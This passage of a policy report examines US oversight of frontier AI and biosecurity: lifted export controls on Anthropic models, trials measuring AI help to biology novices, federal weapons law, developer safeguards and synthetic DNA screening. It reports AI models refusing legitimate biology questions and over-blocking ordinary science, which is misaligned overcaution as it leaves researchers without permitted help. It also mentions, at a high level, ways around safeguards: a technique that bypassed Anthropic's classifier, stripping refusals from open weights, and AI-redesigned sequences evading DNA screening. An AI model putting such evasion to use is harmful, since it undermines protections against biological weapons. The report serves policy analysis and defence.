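No court resolved these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

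On June 26, Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, 18 days after his first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

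By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the new classifier is unlikely to be the only reason the suspension ended. The public record does not show how much weight officials gave to the classifier compared with the company's promises.

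General laws usually apply only after harm or a false statement. The suspension is the main exception, because officials acted without waiting for an attack. But they relied on findings by Amazon's researchers, and no export rule had required anyone to do that research. A developer that could verify users' nationality could also have kept serving Americans, whatever they intended to do with the model. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they may not cover models with published weights.

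### Whether general law is enough

Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the June executive order. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. This partly supports Thierer's complaint that the voluntary review is a licensing regime in practice.

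A better argument for relying on general law is that judges and agencies can apply standards such as "deceptive" or "reasonable care" to a new product without waiting for Congress, whereas a compute threshold can be out of date within a few years. General laws also put few burdens on models that harm nobody. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and most dangerous where people use it. On that view, the law should concentrate on harmful uses.

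Legal action after harm has occurred works well for false advertising, where the FTC can stop the claim and customers may get their money back, but badly for a rare disaster. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, damages would come too late for the victims and could easily exceed the developer's ability to pay. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to test, but a weaker one if they expect to go bankrupt before paying the full cost.

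Export controls can take effect sooner, but officials had great freedom in how they used them. Kessler confirmed that the Fable letter had not gone through an interagency review, which he said the law did not require. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Rozenshtein concluded that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so. Anthropic also wants legislation that applies equally to all frontier developers, though it has an obvious interest in binding its competitors. Congress could add a testing duty of this kind and keep the general laws, which would still apply to fraud and carelessness that the tests did not catch.

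## How much biological help do AI models give, and does federal law limit it?

The largest laboratory trial so far found that AI models from mid-2025 gave beginners little measurable help to complete the main steps of making a virus. Models have since done much better in written tests and in their developers' own exercises. OpenAI and Anthropic now treat their leading models as if they could help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Federal law makes it a crime to build such a weapon or knowingly help someone build one. As of early December 2026, federal law does not require a developer to measure how much help its model gives, or to block any of that help.

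Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much an AI model increases a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other sources such as the internet. A model that only repeats what the person would have found as quickly with a search engine gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for up to eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes their five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial was harmless.

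The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but nobody explained the methods or equipment, and participants had to work out which materials to order. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use on their public products, so the trial measured the help the models could give rather than what an ordinary customer would have received.

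The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). A different result for one or two people could have reversed the order. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, so the work was much harder than they expected, and having so few completions made any effect of AI harder to detect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

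The AI group did better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of its members succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. If AI made no difference, a gap in success rates that large would still appear about 6% of the time. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend.

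The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate means that about 28 would complete it with AI. The interval runs from about 15, if AI misled beginners or wasted their time, to about 52.

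Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, the true multiplier has a 95% probability of lying in that range and about an 86% probability of being above 1, which would mean that AI helped. The trial therefore cannot rule out either no benefit or a doubling, but it makes a tenfold benefit from these AI models very unlikely for people like the participants. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

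The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But they could work only four hours a day, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, so they had less time than a determined person would. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

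### Wrong advice in the transcripts

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing or watching. Some of the trial's findings fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) offers another explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a policy research institute, read participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

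They looked closely at how people chose the pieces of DNA to join and the method for joining them, a decision in the DNA task that takes no manual skill. Poor laboratory technique appears to explain fewer of the failures than the original analysis suggested. In the AI group, 60 people ordered materials, but only 12 ended up with the right product. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having ordered the right pieces, but many of them had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

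Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied. So the practical work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed, at least for those 29, who may have been more capable than the others. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An experienced biologist could have caught many of those errors, but a beginner was unlikely to.

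This matters because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can give users manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They think a new trial could find more uplift, which seems likely. But beginners with better advice might still fail in the laboratory, and nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.

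METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, sees assembling a team that can run such trials well as a bigger obstacle than money. It reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one widely used written biology test. The trials are also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, when all three companies had already released newer models.

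### Tests of expert knowledge

Written tests suggest that AI models are much more capable. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Beginners with AI scored 28%.

The beginners' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested people on computer-based biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of four tests that experts had also taken, beginners with AI beat experts without it. But the models often did better alone than with a beginner, so people were not getting the models' full benefit. About 90% of participants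 said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The large multiplier partly reflects a low starting point. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even assisted beginners got most answers wrong. The ratio of those figures is below 4, so the published multiplier must include some statistical adjustment. The commentary also objects that the tasks required no laboratory work.

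### How developers classify their own models

OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biological capability since it released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Under its safety framework, a model at this level could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said at the release that it had no definitive evidence the agent could do this and applied the label as a precaution.

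Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 sets out. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with it.)

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
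- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whose absence is now the main obstacle, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it said it could not be fully confident either way. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

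The finding that pointed most strongly towards CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with someone skilled at using AI and given 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. However, the exercise had only six teams, no team worked without AI for comparison, and nobody tested the written plans. It is stronger evidence that AI can narrow the gap between non-specialists and specialists than that it can replace laboratory experience.

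Reviewers also found serious weaknesses in Mythos 5. It was poor at coming up with new ideas and recovering from critical errors. In the chemical tests, it presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reaches the same overall result of CB-1 but not CB-2, because several of the weaknesses remained.

Anthropic writes these thresholds itself and can change them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a policy-tracking service, shows that CB-2 used to refer to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification, and no agency had to agree to it. Under the old wording, Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 probably speeds up well-resourced expert teams might have been enough to cross the threshold. The new definition is easier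 to test. Anthropic also put extra biological safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of the model, even though it judged that the threshold had not been reached.

Other developers have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven large developers, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. This comparison of developers is now more than a year old.

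### Why the results differ

The laboratory trial counted the work beginners finished, while the written tests counted correct answers. A model can score well on the tests by explaining why an experiment failed, but a beginner may not notice the failure, or may describe it so badly that the model suggests the wrong fix.

Developers' exercises mostly involve experts. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, reject a bad answer and supply the practical skill that a model lacks, so the same model may help an expert more than a beginner. How much this matters depends on which attackers are most likely. The laboratory trial is the closest evidence on lone amateurs, although the models it tested are out of date. It reveals very little about funded groups with some trained scientists, and for that threat the public has to rely mainly on small exercises run by companies that sell the models.

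Developers have mixed incentives when they report these results. A warning can advertise how powerful a model is, but it can also lead to regulation and force the company to block profitable uses. Outsiders cannot check the results by repeating the tests, because the model versions without safeguards are not publicly available.

The evidence does not show that a chatbot can now guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. But the 2025 trial does not rule this out, because the mistakes that held participants back are the kind that newer models make less often.

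### What federal law prohibits

Several federal laws deal with biological weapons or dangerous pathogens. The table summarises them.

| Law | What it prohibits | Whom it binds | Why it rarely reaches an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons statute (18 U.S.C. 175) | Making, acquiring or keeping a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or knowingly helping a foreign state or organisation do so | Everyone | The developer has no such agent and rarely knows a user's plans |
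| Select agent rules | Holding, using or transferring listed pathogens and toxins without registration | Laboratories, their staff and anyone else with listed material | The rules cover physical material, and a model supplies information |
| Pathogen export controls | Exporting listed pathogens, certain equipment or non-public know-how without a required licence | Exporters, including people who share controlled know-how with foreigners in the United States | Published information is exempt, and help for Americans is not an export |
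| Ban on weapons instruction (18 U.S.C. 842(p)) | Teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending or knowing that it will serve a violent federal crime | Everyone | The developer has to intend the crime or know of the user's plan |

Congress created section 175 in the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Congress also stated that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research, so the crime depends on what a person knows and intends.

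The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* sets a maximum penalty of life in prison. A lesser offence covers people who knowingly hold an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, so prosecutors do not have to prove a planned attack. Another section lets the government ask a court for an injunction, so it can sometimes act before a weapon exists. But the government would still have to connect an AI developer to conduct that the statute prohibits.

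Suppose a man spends months asking a chatbot questions and then grows a dangerous microbe at home, planning to release it. He has broken section 175 even if he never releases it. If the microbe is on the select agent list, keeping it without registration is also a crime. The company behind the chatbot never had the microbe. If it did not know of his plan, it has probably broken none of these laws, even if it never tested the model and the chatbot gave him very good help.

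The case would change if an employee had read messages in which the man announced his plan and the company had left his account open. Prosecutors could then consider charges under the ban on weapons instruction or the law against material support for terrorism, which covers expert advice given by someone who knows its intended use. Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it, but they generally require that the person believed the fact was highly probable. A general awareness that some user might be dangerous would not normally be enough.

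This gives developers a reason not to monitor their users, because a company that does may discover something that makes it liable if it fails to act. Some companies still monitor their users. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). None of the laws in the table had required Anthropic to search for them.

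The select agent rules are stricter than section 175 because they apply regardless of a person's intentions. Laboratories with listed pathogens must register with the government, secure and record their stocks, and submit staff to a federal background check. The rules also cover some genetic material that could produce a listed virus, but not a text file describing the virus or an AI model trained on that file.

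Export controls come closest to regulating information. The Commerce Department can require a licence before someone gives a foreigner non-public know-how for producing a listed pathogen. An AI model's answer could in principle contain such know-how, particularly if the model generated unpublished information. But the developer would need to recognise the answer as controlled, and no rule requires it to search for such answers in advance. The department's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 concerned cyberattacks and did not require other developers to test their models.

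Congress wrote most of these laws to control dangerous materials and punish people who knowingly misuse them. Until recently, a person who gave detailed, tailored help with a weapon would usually have known what it was for. A chatbot can give that help without anyone at the company knowing. State laws on catastrophic risk and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers address biological misuse, but Congress has not added a similar duty to federal law.

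### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules. It might propose a protein that binds to a particular target, so it may let experts make things that do not exist in nature. A chatbot can explain a method in ordinary language, which may increase the number of people who can attempt known work.

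In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that generative AI had helped write a complete, working genome for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Such viruses do not infect people and may be useful against antibiotic-resistant infections. The experiment shows that a model can design a working virus, but skilled scientists chose the target, built the designs and tested them in a laboratory. It is not evidence that an amateur could do the same, or that the method would work for a virus that infects humans.

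General AI models and biological design tools are also becoming less separate. Anthropic already tests its general models on designing biological sequences, and a chatbot that can run other software could operate a design tool for someone who does not know how to use it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project or carried out unsupervised laboratory work to make a dangerous biological agent.

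No federal law requires the makers of design tools to test them for dangerous uses. The reporting duty for large biological models ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, and the voluntary review under the June 2026 order covers only models with strong cyber capabilities. Many design tools come from university laboratories that rely on federal grants, so conditions on those grants could cover the tools.

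### Published weights and training data

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot watch for misuse, close an account or recall the copies, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. Testing before release therefore matters more for these open models than for closed ones, whose developers can add a filter later. Federal law does not distinguish between open and closed models. A company may publish a model's weights without checking what biological help the model gives, provided the company does not knowingly assist a crime.

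*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small comparison from September 2026, in which a biologist and a colleague asked several models a legitimate question about a laboratory technique for diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the leading open-weight models all answered. The colleague, an expert in the subject, gave the best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5 75%. The comparison shows that a user refused by one company's model may simply turn to another, but it does not show how open models handle dangerous requests, because it used a single medical question and a single judge.

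Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers, whose model was one of those used in the genome experiment, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Removing a model's refusals does not give it information it never learned. But hazardous research is hard to separate from useful research, a model with internet access can look up some of what was left out, and anyone with the weights and the missing data can train the model on it.

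No federal law requires this filtering. Scientists publish most pathogen sequences openly, and the select agent rules do not cover sequence data on a computer. Federal limits on biological data mainly concern human genetic data. For example, a 2025 Justice Department rule restricts bulk transfers of such data to countries such as China, but it does not prevent a developer from training a model on virus genomes. Congress could restrict the small part of new research data that is most dangerous, but it would have to decide which scientists could still use it and who would check them.

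### The safeguards developers choose

Developers of closed models generally combine several safeguards. They train the model to decline dangerous requests. They also run classifiers on users' prompts, and sometimes on the model's answers, to stop dangerous exchanges. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also monitor accounts and give vetted users access to capabilities withheld from others, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

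Anthropic's Fable 5 has extra classifiers for advanced biology. When one of them detects a restricted topic in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead. Organisations whose research suffers can apply to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). These measures do not protect the underlying model from theft. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a determined, sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

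Strict filters also block ordinary science. bede.im describes earlier Claude models refusing basic questions about DNA while freely discussing the genomes of disease-causing viruses. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers to block about 85% fewer biology requests, while keeping its restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology. If most of the blocked requests were harmless, researchers gained a great deal and the public lost little protection. Anthropic could judge this from its own records, but it did not have to show them to a federal agency before making the change. It could also have removed the classifiers entirely without breaking any of the laws described above.

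Safeguards on one company's models cannot stop someone who uses another company's, which is one reason RAND recommends several layers of protection. According to Hindustan Times, these include restricting access to models, detecting misuse and screening the materials that an attacker would need. Screening orders for materials such as synthetic DNA can work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

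## Who has to screen orders for synthetic DNA?

No federal statute requires a company that makes synthetic DNA to check what it sells or who buys it. A White House policy issued on November 5, 2026 requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that do check, and it takes full effect in October 2027. As of early December 2026, buyers without federal money can still use a supplier that does not check.

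Screening matters for AI because a model can only provide information. Someone has to turn a design into a physical molecule to use it, and laboratories often order DNA and RNA from specialised companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to make something.

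### How a supplier checks an order

A customer sends the supplier a text file listing a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA. Screening software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, called a sequence of concern, an employee looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use. The supplier then fills, delays or refuses the order.

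Suppose a hospital researcher orders part of a gene from a dangerous virus to develop a diagnostic test. The supplier's software flags the order, and an employee confirms that the researcher works at the hospital and that the project is real. The supplier ships the DNA and keeps a record. If a customer instead gives a home address and cannot explain the order, the supplier should refuse it and tell the authorities. A record of the refused order would let investigators connect it with the customer's other orders.

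### From voluntary checks to a funding condition

Companies began screening before the government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private firms developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily after scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002. In 2009, leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Federal guidance followed in 2010 and was also voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the consortium's system useful but "largely an honor system."

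President Biden's Executive Order 14110 led to a stronger version, the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which presented screening as a way to limit the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. The framework made screening a condition of federal life-science funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. From April 26, 2025, funded scientists were supposed to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, but suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

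The framework at first required suppliers to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) explains. A stretch was a sequence of concern if its closest match belonged to a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. From October 13, 2026, suppliers were supposed to check stretches of 50 nucleotides and also look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a list.

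Before that date, on May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He also wanted the new version to include ways of enforcing it, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement.

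For the next 15 months, it was unclear which standard suppliers should follow. According to ChinaTalk, the administration had dropped the 2024 framework. But Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected the framework's stricter standard to begin on October 13 as planned, and noted that promised guidance on applying it had not appeared. The White House issued the new policy 23 days after October 13.

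### What the November 2026 policy requires

The new policy, NSTM-6, places its main duty on buyers. People and organisations that receive federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers", according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Suppliers do not have to seek certification, but they lose those customers if they don't.

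To be certified, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener, or screening system, that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers chose their own software and declared that they complied. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. This will make it harder for a supplier to ignore a warning in order to keep a customer.

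The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Buyers no longer have to order each sequence from a supplier, so screening has to happen in the machine. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. Under the new policy, the machines must also block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

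However, the machine rules apply only to new equipment. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a story in the journal *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that many older machines are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins but does not require them to.

A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control their laboratories' purchases. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university that knowingly misstated its compliance to get a grant could owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and an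 employee who knew about it could sue on the government's behalf.

These duties take effect in stages over 340 days, ending on October 11, 2027. The schedule depends heavily on NIST, because suppliers cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". A future administration could also revise or withdraw the policy without Congress.

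### The same order from two buyers

Suppose that in November 2027 two laboratories want the same 900-nucleotide piece of a gene from a dangerous virus. One belongs to a university with a federal grant for vaccine research, and the other to a start-up with only private investors.

A university laboratory has to use a certified supplier. A verified screener flags and reports the order, and the supplier checks the scientist and the project before shipping the DNA. If the scientist used an uncertified supplier, the whole university could lose federal funding.

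The start-up can use any supplier. If it picks the university's supplier, it will probably go through the same checks, because running two procedures would be awkward for the supplier. But NTI notes that nothing requires suppliers to screen private customers. If the supplier asked questions, the start-up could cancel and go to a company that asks none, and neither the start-up nor its new supplier would have broken the screening policy. Other laws would still apply if the start-up planned to make a weapon, but the rules on dangerous pathogens usually don't cover a harmless fragment of a virus.

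Most start-ups have good reasons for their orders. The gap matters because a person who wants DNA for an attack can avoid the policy by not taking federal money. A person working alone may also lack the colleagues and safety officers who might notice something wrong in a university laboratory.

The policy could still affect private buyers indirectly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes it will lead suppliers to screen every customer's orders, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous sequences. That is plausible for large suppliers with many university customers. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it may attract the buyers that other companies turn away.

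### What tests of the software found

Screening also has to recognise dangerous sequences that differ from known ones. Software that looks for similarity to known sequences works well when someone orders a gene copied from a known pathogen, but AI models can redesign a protein so that its sequence changes while its function may stay the same.

Researchers tested this weakness in a study published in *Science* in October 2025 and summarised in Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. In tests on computers, some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the software that suppliers use. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, so the study does not establish a working method of attack. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

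The speed of the fixes is encouraging, but the researchers were looking for the gap and told the companies about it. An attacker would not have told them. A fix also helps only if suppliers install it, and under a voluntary system nobody has to check that they have. NIST could use its tests to check certified suppliers, if it repeats them often enough to keep up with new design models.

The 50-nucleotide minimum is another weak point. Esvelt worries that someone could split a dangerous sequence into pieces too short for screening and order them from several suppliers. Turning the pieces into something dangerous would still take skill, but this is getting easier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because of new techniques for assembling short pieces. Their admission carries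 some weight because they work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that has long championed screening. They also say that, without further fixes, AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate.

Sentinel Bio is supporting methods for screening shorter pieces of DNA and software designed to catch AI-assisted attempts to evade screening. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. As far as they can tell, nobody anywhere works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesizers.

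### The bills in Congress and the open letter

Congress could close the gap between federally funded and private buyers by making suppliers responsible for screening. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on January 29, 2026, with support from Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and require the government to review its biosecurity powers and plan how to fill the gaps.

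Violators would face fines instead of losing grants. *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, an article by Fleetwood that opposes the bill, quotes passages setting maximum fines of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. Fleetwood objects that the government would gain permanent control over sequences that scientists also need for vaccines. The bill does let the Secretary choose the listed sequences, but only after consulting industry and researchers, and a badly drawn list could slow useful work.

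| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose orders it covers | Federally funded life scientists' | Federally funded life scientists' | All customers', including private buyers' |
| Who sets the details | White House science office | White House, with standards from NIST | Secretary of Commerce, by regulation |
| Main sanction | No dedicated penalties | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Civil fines |
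| Status in early December 2026 | Replaced | Issued, with full force due in October 2027 | Proposed |

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. This is probably the bill that ChinaTalk attributes to August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, and describes as narrower than the Senate's. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants the sponsors to combine them. The version NTI prefers would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop DNA synthesizers that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

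Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI is aiming for a law early in the new Congress.

On June 3, 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an appeal for mandatory screening and record-keeping (reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) also signed it, according to ChinaTalk. The signatories asked Congress to act that session and to set one national standard. They argued that records can reveal a pattern across orders that look harmless individually, and that people are less likely to misuse synthetic DNA if they know their orders can be traced.

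The AI company heads had little to lose by signing the letter, because DNA suppliers pay for screening and the letter contains no demands on AI developers. But major suppliers have also endorsed a law for the whole American market, partly because it would impose the same costs on competitors that now skip screening.

### Cost, false alarms and foreign suppliers

Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally makes a supplier turn away a sale. Gammack writes that a competitor without those costs may win the customer. In an older WNYC radio story, *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands*, Gronvall explained that DNA keeps getting cheaper while screening costs stay roughly fixed, so screening takes up a growing share of the price. This is a good reason to require every supplier to screen, so that none can undercut the others by skipping it.

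The fixed costs of screening could still be harder for small suppliers to bear than for large ones. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the risks. She recommends expanding the industry of outside screening firms, which could let small suppliers pay for checks as needed instead of building their own systems. Esvelt expects the new policy to create a great deal of work for university biosafety officers as well.

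False alarms account for much of the expense of screening. Software can clear most orders automatically, but Gronvall notes that a near-match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. At an hour per review, a supplier that gets 100,000 orders a year and flags 1% of them would spend 1,000 hours on reviews, about half of one person's working year, even if every customer were honest. At a 5% flag rate, the reviews would occupy two or three people.

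Checking shorter pieces tends to raise the rate of false alarms, because a short sequence is more likely to also appear in harmless organisms. The 2024 framework partly addressed this by letting suppliers exempt sequences that matched a listed pathogen but posed no known risk. A well-maintained national list of such sequences could spare each supplier from investigating the same harmless match.

The hardest objection to answer is that a buyer whom American companies refuse could try a foreign one. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies, according to ChinaTalk. Washington has some influence over foreign suppliers because those that want to sell to federally funded American laboratories will need certification. Hopkins argues that such requirements could spread screening around the world without a treaty. They would have little effect on a company that sells only outside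 the United States.

A person can also make dangerous material without ordering synthetic DNA, for example by altering DNA from an existing organism. Gronvall therefore considers screening one necessary tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

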